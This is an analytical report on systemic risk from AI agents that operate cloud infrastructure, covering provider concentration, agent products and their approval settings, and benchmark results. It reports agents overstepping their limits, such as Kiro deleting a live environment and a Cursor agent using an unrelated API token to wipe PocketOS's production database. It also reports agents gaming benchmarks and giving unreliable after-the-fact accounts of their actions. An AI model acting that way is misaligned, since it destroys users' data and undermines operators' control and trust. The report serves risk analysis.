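# Systemic risk from AI agents that operate cloud and critical infrastructure

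## Shared infrastructure, the agents that run it, and how failures spread

Shared infrastructure is any cloud, network, software service or utility that many organisations depend on at once. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google own large data centres and rent out computing power, storage and finished software over the internet. Electricity grids and telephone networks are older examples of shared infrastructure. Engineers run these systems with the help of automatic programs, and have begun to hand part of the work to AI agents, which can diagnose a fault and then change the system to repair it. A wrong change to a system shared by thousands of organisations could stop work at some that do not know the agent exists. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure from the Australian research agency CSIRO, judge that organisations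 are adopting these AI systems faster than methods for assuring their safety are maturing.

### How a hospital or council comes to depend on a few clouds

A hospital that rents cloud servers for its appointment system knows it depends on that cloud, because it pays the bill. It may also depend on cloud providers indirectly, through its suppliers. The firm that sells it laboratory software may run that software on Amazon's cloud, and its payroll firm may use Microsoft's. The hospital has contracts with these firms but not with their cloud providers, and it may never learn who those providers are.

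Both depend on a few services that almost every other program needs. An identity service checks passwords and admits staff to their other systems. Email carries referrals and orders. The domain name system (DNS) turns a web address into the numerical address of a machine. If the identity service stops, a nurse cannot open patient records even though the records system is working.

Computer Weekly's *Data dive* traced such links for 19 UK government departments and 10 local councils, using public domain-name records and registers of who owns which network addresses. It found 2,823 connections, including 466 to Microsoft, 264 to Google and 137 to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Two thirds of the connections stayed within government's own or local infrastructure, which somewhat weakens the article's claim that the big providers dominate. But a simple count weights every connection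 equally, and the outward ones include the mail gateways, logins and domain names that staff and the public use to reach the rest. Computer Weekly also found that Microsoft tends to handle routing and internal identity, while Google mostly verifies domains and authenticates users. A council that buys from both may therefore need both services to work, rather than having one as a backup for the other.

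The move towards a few suppliers is easiest to see in email. In *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, Berezin (2026), who works for an email-marketing firm, examined where the million most popular internet domains receive their mail. In 2016, 44.6% of the domains with mail ran their own server; by July 2026, 22.4% did. Google now receives mail for 21.8% and Microsoft for 16.8%, while the next named provider has 1.9%. The trend is approximate, because the list of domains changed in 2022 and the method counts some commercial gateways as self-hosting, but those faults can't easily explain a fall by half.

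*Measuring Post-Quantum TLS Deployment Across UK Internet Sectors* (2026) measures provider concentration in the UK with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of providers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. Web servers in the sample scored 1,378, about the same as a market with seven equal providers. Mail servers scored 2,797, equivalent to between three and four equal providers. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) cites measurements by Moura and colleagues in which a small number of cloud providers also handled a disproportionate share of domain-name look-ups worldwide.

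Dependence on a single provider is not technically inevitable. IT:U's *Making the invisible visible*, an Austrian university's account of its map of European municipalities, describes heavy reliance on Microsoft for email in Austria and a much wider spread of local providers in neighbouring Germany. Where reliance is heavy, an email fault can disrupt public services. Financial Express (2026) reported that British police forces could not receive crime reports online during a Microsoft 365 outage in November 2026.

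### How concentrated the cloud is, and how often it fails

Most figures for cloud concentration come from one market-research firm, Synergy Research Group. For the third quarter of 2026, it put AWS at 26% of world spending on cloud infrastructure services, Microsoft at 19% and Google at 16%, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Oracle and Alibaba were next with 4% each, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026). Synergy belongs to TechInsights, according to ServerNews' *Квартальный объём мирового рынка облачных инфраструктур вырос в полтора раза* (2026). TechInsights sells market-share data by subscription, according to its page *Cloud Infrastructure Services*.

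Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) shows the three leading cloud providers' combined share rising from 61% in 2023 to 63% in 2025. It has since slipped back to 61%. This drop is probably poor evidence that the market has become more diverse for a hospital, because about a third of the market now consists of AI services, and the newcomers taking share mostly sell computing for AI rather than hosting for patient records. Market share also measures spending, which is only a proxy for dependence, and much work still runs on organisations' own machines. The analyst firm Omdia, cited in TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3*, estimated that 36% of all computing workloads ran in the cloud in 2025, the same share as on customers' own premises.

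Estimates of how often these services fail vary by source, and several of the sources have a commercial interest. The Uptime Institute, for example, certifies data centres and sells assessments of them. In *Annual outage analysis 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) report from the institute's surveys that 50% of data-centre operators had an impactful outage in the three years to 2025, down from 74% in the 2020 survey. Of those affected, one in ten rated their worst outage serious or severe. The institute also collects outages from the press and other public sources, and found 122 in 2025. It is unclear how many of these were serious or severe, because the report gives a figure of 15 to 20 in most years, but its percentages for 2025 imply about 40.

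Parametrix, which insures businesses against cloud downtime, reported in *Critical Cloud Outage Events Down in 2025, But Outage Risk Remains Significant* (2026) that hours of critical disruption fell from 244.8 in 2024 to 175.3 in 2025. Every major cloud still had at least one damaging outage in 2025, and the AWS failure that October was the largest event the company had ever recorded.

Surveys provide fairly good evidence that the ordinary data centre has become more dependable, but there is no comparable evidence that the largest failures are getting smaller. One count shows major outages becoming more frequent in 2026. Control Plane's Cloud Outage Tracker lists 62 major outages at AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and the network company Cloudflare since January 2020, Financial Express reports. Of these, 18 occurred between January and 10 November 2026, compared with roughly seven a year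 over the previous six years. The increase is not good evidence that automation is failing, since the 2026 entries include drone strikes on AWS sites in the Gulf, lightning, overheating and a backup generator that did not start. The *H1 2026 Cloud SaaS Reliability Report* (2026), from the outage-monitoring vendor IncidentHub, lists 30,246 outages in six months, but it uses a much broader definition that includes a local fault at a single Cloudflare site.

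### What an operations agent is

An operations agent is an AI system that investigates and changes running infrastructure through tools, with or without a person's approval of each action. The tools are usually the same ones engineers use: searches through logs, commands to servers, and requests to the control plane, which is the part of a cloud that creates, configures and directs resources, as distinct from the resources doing the work. (The outage tracker merely shares the name.)

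Suppose the hospital's appointment system slows down. Fixed-rule automation might add a server, because an engineer once wrote a rule to add one whenever load stays above 80% for five minutes. A chatbot that only advises could suggest, after someone pastes in the error messages, that the database has run out of connections, but it can't change the database. An operations agent can search the logs itself, find that someone lowered the connection limit overnight, and raise it again, even if no one anticipated that fault or wrote a rule for fixing it.

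This flexibility makes agents useful but also introduces a new source of error. An engineer can list every action that a fixed rule may take, though not every situation in which the rule will misfire. An agent built on a language model can take any action its permissions allow, and it may respond differently to the same situation each time. Thapa and colleagues point out that critical infrastructure has traditionally relied on bounded behaviour and decisions made at human pace, and that AI agents weaken both assumptions.

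Ordinary software and automation caused most of the large past outages. These outages are still good evidence of how damage spreads, because once a bad command has reached a shared system, it should matter little whether a script or an AI model issued it. They are much weaker evidence of how often an AI agent will issue a bad command.

### Four levels of autonomy

Agents differ in how much they may do without a person. The table follows the slow appointment system through four levels.

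| Level | What the agent does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Reports that database connections are running out | Finds the cause and repairs it |
| Recommend | Proposes restoring the old connection limit | Judges the proposal and makes the change by hand |
| Act after approval | Prepares the change and carries it out once someone agrees | Approves or refuses each action |
| Act alone within limits | Restores the old limit and reports afterwards | Sets the limits beforehand and reviews the record |

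A level of autonomy applies to a kind of action more than to an agent. The same agent might restart a server alone, need approval to change a network setting, and be unable to delete a database. Thapa and colleagues use the term "bounded deployment" for such arrangements, which combine narrow permissions, isolation from other systems, a way to undo each change, and points where a human must approve. These limits are firm only if the infrastructure blocks forbidden commands. A written instruction not to do something is a much weaker barrier when the model has a password that would let it do so.

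Human approval can also fail. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical electricity grid scenario in which an attacker corrupts a document that an AI assistant consults, and the assistant then recommends an unsafe switching action. The human operator is formally in charge throughout, but is tired and short of time and information, and accepts the recommendation because it looks like normal procedure.

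The danger depends on both the level and the blast radius, which is what engineers call the set of systems and people that one faulty action can affect. Even if an agent must get approval for every change to an identity service used by ten thousand organisations, a single careless approval could do far more harm than an agent acting alone on one hospital server, because the blast radius is much larger.

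### Cascades and common causes

Failures spread in two main ways. In a cascade, one failure causes further failures in systems that depend on the first or take over its work. IncidentHub's *Major Cloud Outages of 2025* describes a small one at Microsoft. On 8 January 2025 the trouble began with a change to network configuration in one Azure region, East US 2. A messaging service that the control plane used to send network settings to individual machines lost its indexing data. The settings therefore did not arrive, and customers of several other services met dropped connections and long delays. (The programs that should have received the settings go by the name of "agents", but they are ordinary software and have nothing to do with AI.)

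Protective measures can also contribute to a cascade of failures. One such measure is failover, which automatically transfers work from a failed or overloaded system to another. If two equally sized data centres each run at 60% of capacity and one fails, failover puts the other at 120%, and it fails too. If each had been running at 45%, the second could have carried the full load at 90% of its capacity.

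In a common-cause failure, several systems fail together because they share a component, a model or an update. On 12 June 2025, according to Parametrix, a faulty update to a quota policy, which governs how much of a service each customer may use, disrupted core Google Cloud services around the world. The same fault hit all the regions directly rather than spreading from one to another. This was also an ordinary software change, and neither account mentions an AI agent.

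Cascades and common-cause failures need different remedies. Spare capacity helps against a cascade, and so does a bulkhead, which is a partition meant to keep a failure inside one group of systems. A second copy does little against a common cause if it contains the same fault. Thapa and colleagues extend this concern to AI, arguing that organisations that look independent may rely on the same model, software library or update channel, and so may be open to the same error. This is an inference from how the systems are built, and outage records do not yet show such a pattern.

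### Systemic failure and the four roles

A failure is systemic, rather than just large, when its harm falls largely on organisations that neither caused it nor could have stopped it. When a single data centre fails, a customer that chose not to pay for a second location bears some responsibility for its own downtime, because cloud companies tell customers to plan for such faults. But Uptime Institute's *Cloud availability improved in 2025* (2026) reports that Google Cloud and Azure both had outages that year across many regions at once, and that applications probably went down even where customers had arranged failover to another region, as cloud companies advise.

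Many organisations do not assess their exposure to systemic risk from third parties. Donnellan and colleagues report that, of 310 respondents to Uptime's resiliency survey, 83% included data-centre operations in their risk assessments but only 39% included this risk. They warn that a single failure can reach organisations only loosely connected to the one where it began.

Responsibility for an agent's mistake may fall on any of four parties. The agent supplier builds the agent or the model it runs on. The provider sells the shared service, such as cloud computing. The operator runs the agent and gives it authority over infrastructure. The customer, such as a hospital, bank or council, relies on the shared service.

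One firm may hold several of these roles. Google builds AI models, sells a cloud and operates the data centres behind it. Anthropic, known as a developer of AI models, now also has 2% of the cloud infrastructure market, according to Synergy figures reported by ChannelNews. A software firm that hosts patient records on AWS is Amazon's customer and the hospital's provider. The hospital is usually only a customer, with no say over which agents work on the systems it depends on. But if its technicians let an agent manage the servers it rents, the hospital also becomes an operator and is responsible for the permissions it gave the agent.

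## What operations agents may do in 2026, and how reliable they are

Cloud companies now sell operations agents as ordinary products. A hospital technician can turn one on from the same web console that controls the hospital's rented servers. The harm it could do depends largely on its permissions and on which changes need a person's approval. The main products differ on both.

### AWS Ops Agent

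Amazon announced the general availability of AWS Ops Agent in December 2026 at re:Invent, its annual cloud conference (MarketBeat, 2026). Amazon had previewed the product's predecessor, AWS DevOps Agent, at the 2025 conference and released it for general use in spring 2026 (InfoQ, *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation*, 2026).

An alarm, a support ticket or a person can start an investigation by AWS's DevOps Agent. The agent then reads performance measurements, logs, code changes and software release history, and proposes a root cause and a repair plan, according to AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent*. At first it was meant to make no changes itself, and in December 2025 AWS advised customers to grant it read-only permissions. AWS's *Document history* lists "directed actions", changes the agent makes at an operator's request, from 25 August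 2026.

In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) tested directed actions that week and quoted the rules from Amazon's documentation. The feature is off until someone registers a role (a set of permissions the agent can borrow) and then enables agent actions in the settings. Amazon's ready-made role permits nearly everything except managing identities and credentials. But an operator must approve each change, and the agent then receives temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation. The operation must also be on a list that Amazon maintains.

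The agent refuses to delete servers, storage or databases, or to alter the boundaries that limit its own permissions, even if its role allows it and an operator approves. The ban on deletion is important because an agent reportedly deleted a live system behind AWS Cost Explorer, Amazon's tool for tracking cloud bills.

Under these rules, no setting turns approval off. However, according to AWS's *ApprovalAction*, other programs can receive the agent's request and send back a decision, so a customer might be able to write a program that approves everything. This is an inference from the interface, and Amazon may have safeguards against it.

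Amazon's logging service, CloudTrail, records the changes that the agent makes. In November 2026, AWS began letting customers connect a whole group of accounts to one agent instead of adding them one by one, which widens what the agent can read. Changes still require a role in each account, which limits the damage the agent can do if the customer grants those roles sparingly.

### Azure SRE Agent and New Relic Autopilot

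Microsoft's agent is named after site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping running systems available. Microsoft says the agent can run any operation that Azure's command-line tool offers, and that it runs read-only commands immediately. Its "run mode" determines how it handles commands that change something. In Review mode, it proposes the change and waits for an answer, while in Autonomous mode it makes the change and reports afterwards.

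In October 2025 Microsoft announced that the agent would by default never change Azure resources without explicit human approval. But its current documentation lists Autonomous as the default mode for incident response plans and scheduled tasks, the two kinds of work that start without a person. Review is still the agent's general setting, but it applies only where a plan has no mode of its own. Microsoft recommends Review for incidents on production systems, the ones real users depend on, so a customer who accepts the default for a response plan may be going against Microsoft's advice.

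Only staff with the Administrator role can approve a change, but anyone who creates or edits a response plan can quietly remove the need for approval through the mode they choose. Permissions are a firmer limit. According to Microsoft, an agent with read-only permission must ask an Administrator to lend it credentials for each change, even in Autonomous mode, and gives them up afterwards. A hospital that wants a person involved in every repair should therefore choose Review mode and also withhold permission to make changes.

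Review mode requires approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure, so the agent can send emails and post messages to staff without approval unless the customer adds separate controls. According to Microsoft, staff with the lowest role, Reader, can view the agent's conversations, logs and incidents.

Agents can also work across company boundaries. Microsoft says its Azure SRE Agent can investigate systems on Amazon's and Google's clouds, although connections to Google's start with read-only access. New Relic (2026), which sells monitoring software, has linked its group of agents, Autopilot, to Amazon's so that they can investigate incidents together. New Relic's agents contribute information about the application, and Amazon's contribute information about the servers and networks beneath it. This could catch errors that either group would make alone. But one agent could also treat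 another's mistaken conclusion as evidence, and the customer might later have to work out which supplier's agent went wrong.

### One repair from alarm to undo

A repair usually starts with an alarm. *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a set-up that Amazon published for firewall faults. An alarm triggers a notification, which a small program signs and forwards to the agent. The agent reads the firewall's logs and rules, traffic routes, and recent configuration changes, then tries to identify which change caused the disruption.

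Takayama followed a similar repair to completion, using a demonstration fault that cut servers off from the internet. The agent diagnosed a missing network route and proposed creating it. After Takayama approved the request in the chat window, the agent added the route. Takayama then confirmed in the console that the route existed and the application had recovered.

An earlier attempt had stopped before execution. Takayama had removed the firewall rule that admitted traffic to a database, and the agent's plan included restoring it. Amazon's list did not include that operation, so the infrastructure blocked a repair that would probably have worked. This is a drawback of such limits, but to block only bad repairs, the people who write the list would have to know in advance which repairs were bad.

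A wrong diagnosis only wastes time until it leads to a wrong action, which happens when someone approves the action or, in Autonomous mode, as soon as the agent reaches the diagnosis. Suppose the hospital's security staff block a web address overnight because malware is using it, and the appointment system needs the same address. The agent finds the new rule and proposes to remove it. The agent has correctly identified the cause of the fault, but it wrongly treats the rule as a mistake. An approver who asks only whether the rule explains the outage will agree to remove it. The check afterwards will also pass, because the appointment system works again.

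Undoing the repair would then mean restoring the rule. Since 2 December 2026, Amazon's documentation has covered running a repair plan one stage at a time, stopping it partway and rolling back its changes. A person may still have to make some reversals. For example, undoing the creation of a database means deleting it, which the agent would not do under the August rules.

### Limits enforced outside the agent

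Customers can add their own limits. AWS Greenlight, which Amazon released as a preview in December 2026, turns plain-language instructions into formal rules, according to ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026). Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent* explains that Greenlight checks the rules for contradictions and that software separate from the agent then enforces them. An agent that misreads its instructions therefore can't override a rule.

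Goldstuck reports that Matt Garman, who runs AWS, argued for the product by calculating that an agent that is right 99.9% of the time has about a 37% chance of getting 1,000 decisions in a row right (0.999^1000). The arithmetic is correct if the errors are independent, but most repairs involve far fewer decisions. Over 30 decisions, the same agent would make no mistakes 97% of the time. The 37% figure is more relevant to an agent that makes thousands of small changes a week without anyone checking them. Greenlight only stops actions that break a rule, so it would have kept the hospital's malware block in place only if someone had written a rule protecting it.

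Brittany Doncaster, chief architect at Delta Air Lines, said that the airline's agents work under human supervision and that a switch blocks traffic to an agent within seconds if its evaluation scores cross a threshold, MarketBeat reports. A smaller drop in the scores triggers a warning first, and Delta can apply the switch to one agent or to all of them, according to HeadTopics' *AWS 재인벤트 2026, 델타항공과 콕스 오토모티브 AI 안전 시스템 공개* (2026). Delta also tags every action with the identity of the person who requested it, which makes responsibility easier to trace.

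Delta's examples involve changing and cancelling bookings, so the switch is only indirect evidence about agents that run infrastructure. The switch should work well when an agent's performance declines over hours, but less well against a single bad command, which could finish before any score fell. Cutting off an agent mid-repair might also leave the system half changed.

### How often agents diagnose and repair correctly

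*SREGym* (Clark, Su et al., 2026) tested agents on 90 faults in live systems. Each test runs a working application, such as a mock hotel-booking site, under simulated traffic. The researchers then break something, for example by setting a wrong port number or making a disk return errors. The agent has 30 minutes to submit a written diagnosis and repair the system, and it can run commands without anyone's approval. An AI model marks the diagnosis against nine yes-or-no questions, and its verdicts matched a human expert's in 95% of a sample of 100. A program checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy.

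Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are general coding agents. Stratus is a research agent built for operations, and it shares several authors with SREGym. Each combination of agent and model tried every problem three times. The figures in brackets come from runs in which the researchers added brief, unrelated disturbances like those in a busy production system.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
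|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% (62.6%) | 75.6% (76.3%) | 60.7% (53.7%) |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% (59.3%) | 63.7% (61.9%) | 53.3% (45.9%) |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% (51.5%) | 78.5% (61.1%) | 54.8% (39.6%) |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% (38.1%) | 40.4% (41.9%) | 27.4% (26.7%) |

The disturbances made diagnosis worse for every combination. The agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly, and in several cases they found evidence of the real fault but disregarded it because it did not fit the disturbance they were investigating. Clark and colleagues conclude that the disturbances harm repair less than diagnosis. That is true of three combinations, but Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 lost 17 points on repair and 10 on diagnosis.

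Agents often repaired a system after misdiagnosing the fault. Without disturbances, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 repaired the system in 62% of the runs where its diagnosis was wrong, and these runs made up nearly a third of all its successful repairs. Sometimes the agent matched a familiar symptom to a familiar remedy, and sometimes it noticed that the fault had persisted and tried something else. A restart that works for unknown reasons may be good enough on a quiet night, but it may leave the underlying fault in place.

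Unfamiliar faults were much harder. Claude Code diagnosed and repaired the fault in 60.8% of runs on the 34 problems from two older benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, but did so in only 28.2% of runs on 13 problems of new kinds. Codex's rate fell from 57.8% to 15.4%. Thirteen problems is a small sample, and Claude Code did better on them with disturbances than without, which suggests that chance affected the results. Individual failures are more informative than these rates. For example, when a disk returned errors, Claude Code and Stratus attributed them to the application's code and never proposed examining the disk.

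One of the new problems produces a self-sustaining overload. Programs wait only 50 milliseconds for an answer and then retry up to 30 times, so a brief slowdown sets off a flood of repeated requests that continues after the original cause has gone. On problems of this kind, no agent identified both causes of the continuing overload, which were the application's settings and a shortage of computing resources. This is worrying for shared infrastructure, where large failures often involve several systems making one another worse.

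High scores on the older benchmarks are weaker evidence that an agent can fix faults reliably. Clark and colleagues report that in 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems, a simple loop that keeps restarting programs can clear the alert without fixing the fault. An agent could also find and disable the program the benchmark uses to cause the fault, which doesn't exist in a real outage. SREGym hides that program and checks the state of the system instead of the alert.

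SREGym's published scores date from May 2026. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, some of which Amazon offers on its cloud, according to ETV Bharat. These newer models would probably score higher, but it is unclear whether they would improve as much on unfamiliar faults as on routine ones.

SREGym's main scores don't measure how often a repair made matters worse, because a repair that does nothing fails in the same way as one that breaks a second service. One indirect sign of the risk is that, in runs without disturbances, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.88 after a correct one. An extra attempt takes only a few minutes in a test system, but in a hospital's live system it would be another change based on a wrong diagnosis.

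### What undo can and cannot reverse

Clark and colleagues credit Stratus's high repair rate to its ability to undo a failed attempt and try again. This resembles a database transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or are all undone. An agent with transactional undo records the system's state, makes its changes, and checks whether the system is healthier. If not, it restores the recorded state before trying again, so damage from failed attempts doesn't accumulate and the next diagnosis starts from the original fault.

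Returning to an earlier state works best for settings. If an agent lowers a connection limit and the appointment system gets slower, restoring the old number puts the setting back exactly. Changes to data are harder to undo. If the agent restores the wrong copy of the appointment database and patients make 200 bookings before anyone notices, returning to the earlier state would erase those bookings. Nobody can recover a deleted database that has no backup, or make a password secret again after the agent has printed it in a public log.

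Actions that reach people are also irreversible. An agent can't recall an email telling staff that a system is safe to use. Azure SRE Agent can send such an email without approval in Review mode, so its default protection misses some irreversible actions even though it covers many changes that an operator could reverse.

Undo also works only within the system that the agent controls. If a bad change takes an identity service down for ten minutes, reversing it lets staff log in again, but it does not reinstate surgeries that a hospital postponed during the outage or restart a customer's program that crashed when it could not log in. The agent must still have access to undo a change, and a wrong network change can cut it off from the machines it needs to repair.

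### What the tests leave out, and the evidence of benefits

SREGym's applications have simulated users but no dependent organisations. An agent that restarts a payment service at noon can earn the same score as one that waits until midnight, if the service ends up healthy. The tests also run within a single cluster of machines, so they can't measure what happens when an agent changes a service that thousands of companies share, or when many customers' agents respond to the same outage at once. Rare combinations of faults are under-represented because researchers have to think of a fault before they can build it.

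The tests also leave out human approval, so they are hard to apply to products that require it. SREGym's results can't be used to estimate how many wrong diagnoses an approver would catch.

The evidence of benefits comes mainly from companies that sell agents. AWS reports that engineers at WGU, an American online university, used DevOps Agent to resolve a disruption in 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours. This is a single incident chosen by the vendor. The account is still plausible, because the agent searched internal documentation and found a crucial fact that the engineers had not discovered, and language models are good at searching large amounts of text quickly.

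SREGym provides more independent evidence of speed. In runs without disturbances, Codex took a little over six minutes on average to complete a repair, and Claude Code took just under twelve. These averages count each run that timed out as 30 minutes. Clark and colleagues did not report times for human engineers on the same faults, so we can't calculate how much time the agents would save. Still, the figures suggest that an agent can often finish before an engineer woken at night has logged in and read the alerts. For a routine fault on one hospital's server, that could be a substantial benefit, and the ability to undo changes would limit the harm from many failed attempts. When a wrong change could affect many systems, the same speed leaves people less time to stop it.

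## Two agents reported to have deleted live systems: AWS Cost Explorer and PocketOS

In two reported cases, a coding agent deleted a live system while trying to solve a smaller problem. In December 2025, Amazon's agent Kiro reportedly deleted and rebuilt the system behind the company's bill-tracking tool, AWS Cost Explorer. In April 2026, another agent deleted the database of PocketOS, an American company that provides booking and payment software to car-rental firms. Developers mainly use coding agents to write software, but these two were acting as operations agents because they were changing infrastructure that was already in use.

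The evidence about PocketOS is better than the evidence about Kiro. PocketOS and its hosting provider both described the deletion publicly and agree on most of what happened, while the account of Kiro comes from unnamed people. Some caution is reasonable with any such report. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to check 253 reported incidents against the most detailed sources accessible, and corrected 76 of the records. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

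### The Cost Explorer outage

The main account is the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, published on 20 February 2026. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes in mid-December, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours.

An environment usually means the servers, settings and stored data that a program runs on. Deleting and rebuilding one is a normal way to fix a test system, because nobody needs its contents and rebuilding can be quicker than finding the fault. Doing the same to a live system takes the service down until the rebuild finishes.

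Other coding agents have made this kind of mistake. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions, describes a developer who wanted to let users log in without a password. The agent edited the configuration for Terraform, which builds cloud resources from a written description, and the edit replaced the store of user accounts. According to the developer, this destroyed existing users' data, and the agent's next change would have deleted the store again.

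Kiro may have gone wrong in a similar way, but this is a guess. AWS wrote an internal report on the outage and never made it public, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. So outsiders can't check why Kiro deleted the live system or why recovery took so long.

### What Amazon accepts and what it disputes

Amazon published a reply the next day, blaming the interruption on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Amazon accepts that Cost Explorer went down in one region in December. *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* quotes a statement to The Decoder in which AWS said this was one of its two regions in mainland China. Amazon also accepts that an AI tool was involved, but told the Financial Times that this was a coincidence.

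In its published reply, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. It called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted, and said no customers had asked about it.

Amazon and the employees who spoke to the Financial Times agree that the permissions were too broad. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The employees said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

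It is less clear whether anyone approved the deletion itself. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default, so either the engineer agreed to the deletion or someone had changed the setting. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which makes a changed setting more likely. If the engineer did agree, human approval failed as well as permissions.

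Employees also described an earlier disruption involving Amazon Q Developer, an older AI coding tool. In its reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". But the Financial Times had quoted Amazon as saying "in both instances, this was user error" and that the earlier one did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". These statements are consistent if the earlier incident happened but disrupted only an internal system, in which case Amazon's denial would cover only the incident's effect on AWS.

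### Could any developer tool have caused it?

Amazon argues that the same fault could have occurred with any developer tool, or with no tool at all. An earlier AWS outage supports this. GeekWire reported that an AWS developer mistakenly ran a maintenance process on live data on 24 December 2012. The process deleted records that Amazon's load balancers needed to spread incoming traffic across customers' servers. Netflix lost its streaming service in Canada, Latin America and the United States, and did not fully restore it until late on Christmas morning, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IT Hiccups of the Week*.

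AWS said a few developers had permanent access to this data, when they should have needed approval each time. A person with excess permissions made much the same mistake without AI 13 years before the Kiro incident.

This shows that a person could have caused the outage, but it leaves open whether an agent is more likely to. Gizmodo objected that a person could have made the error but didn't. That reply is weak on its own, because someone or something is operating the system in every accident. The relevant comparison is how often agents and engineers make such mistakes when they have the same permissions. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, but it gave no error rates with or without them.

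Wang and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence by rebuilding reported incidents offline, each in two versions that differ only in the hazard the original report blamed. In one of these incidents, in July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of the firm SaaStr, even though the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. The software's tests use the live database in the version with the hazard and a temporary database in the control version. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 control sessions.

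Across the rebuilt incidents, agents based on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs. In runs without the hazard blamed for the incident, the rate was at most 1%. This supports Amazon's emphasis on permissions, since removing dangerous access prevented nearly all the harm. But "coincidence" is a poor description, because agents with such access often misused it with no attacker involved. The rates don't apply to ordinary work, because the researchers built every test around a known accident. They also reported no results for human engineers, which Amazon's argument needs for comparison.

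Agents can also use excess permissions many times before anything goes wrong. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had turned off approvals on machines that held credentials for live databases. Two of their agents deleted tables from production systems. Both tables were temporary and the developers intended to rebuild them, so the organisation lost nothing and did not treat the deletions as security incidents. This single anonymised example suggests that a dangerous set-up can be absent from counts of harmful incidents.

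### "User error" and "AI error"

The two labels are compatible. In the reported outage, an engineer had excess permissions and an agent chose a destructive repair, and changing either would probably have prevented the outage.

Whether the accident is called "user error" or "AI error" makes little difference to Cost Explorer's customers. Amazon employed the engineer, built the agent and ran the service, so the error was Amazon's either way. The label matters much more to a company that buys Kiro. If that company had the same accident, it would be at fault under "user error", but Amazon would bear at least some of the fault under "AI error". Amazon therefore has a commercial reason to prefer "user error", although that doesn't make the label wrong.

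The Decoder argued that Amazon's claim of user error fits poorly with its adding safeguards only after the incidents. The argument is not strong, because those safeguards would also catch human mistakes, and AWS added a similar one after the human error of 2012. Still, the new safeguards suggest that the problem was in how Amazon granted access, not just in one engineer's carelessness.

A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after a series of outages in Amazon's retail business. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quoted a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reported that someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its systems had allowed a user error to have a broader impact than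 it should have. An earlier Fortune article (2026) reported that Amazon also said none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and denied that junior engineers would need senior sign-off. The edit is evidence that Amazon's account changed, but it doesn't establish which version was right.

### How an agent reached PocketOS's live database

PocketOS lost its database on Friday, 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the fullest account.

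The agent was working in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that some credentials did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume (a storage area) at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. In a file unrelated to its task, it found an API token, a kind of password that lets one program give commands to another. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted. The agent sent a single command, which deleted the live database within nine seconds.

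When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That is plausible, but a language model composes such an explanation afterwards, and it may not describe what led to the command. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) argues, in discussing the Replit case, that investigators should rely on logs, database states and backups when an agent has given false information. Better evidence about PocketOS than the agent's confession comes from Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, who confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete the production volume.

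Cursor's agent also had written rules, though no written rule could have reduced the token's permissions. The rule it quoted in its confession prohibited destructive "git" commands, which alter the stored history of a program's code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume through Railway is a different operation, so the agent may have violated the rule's purpose but not its wording.

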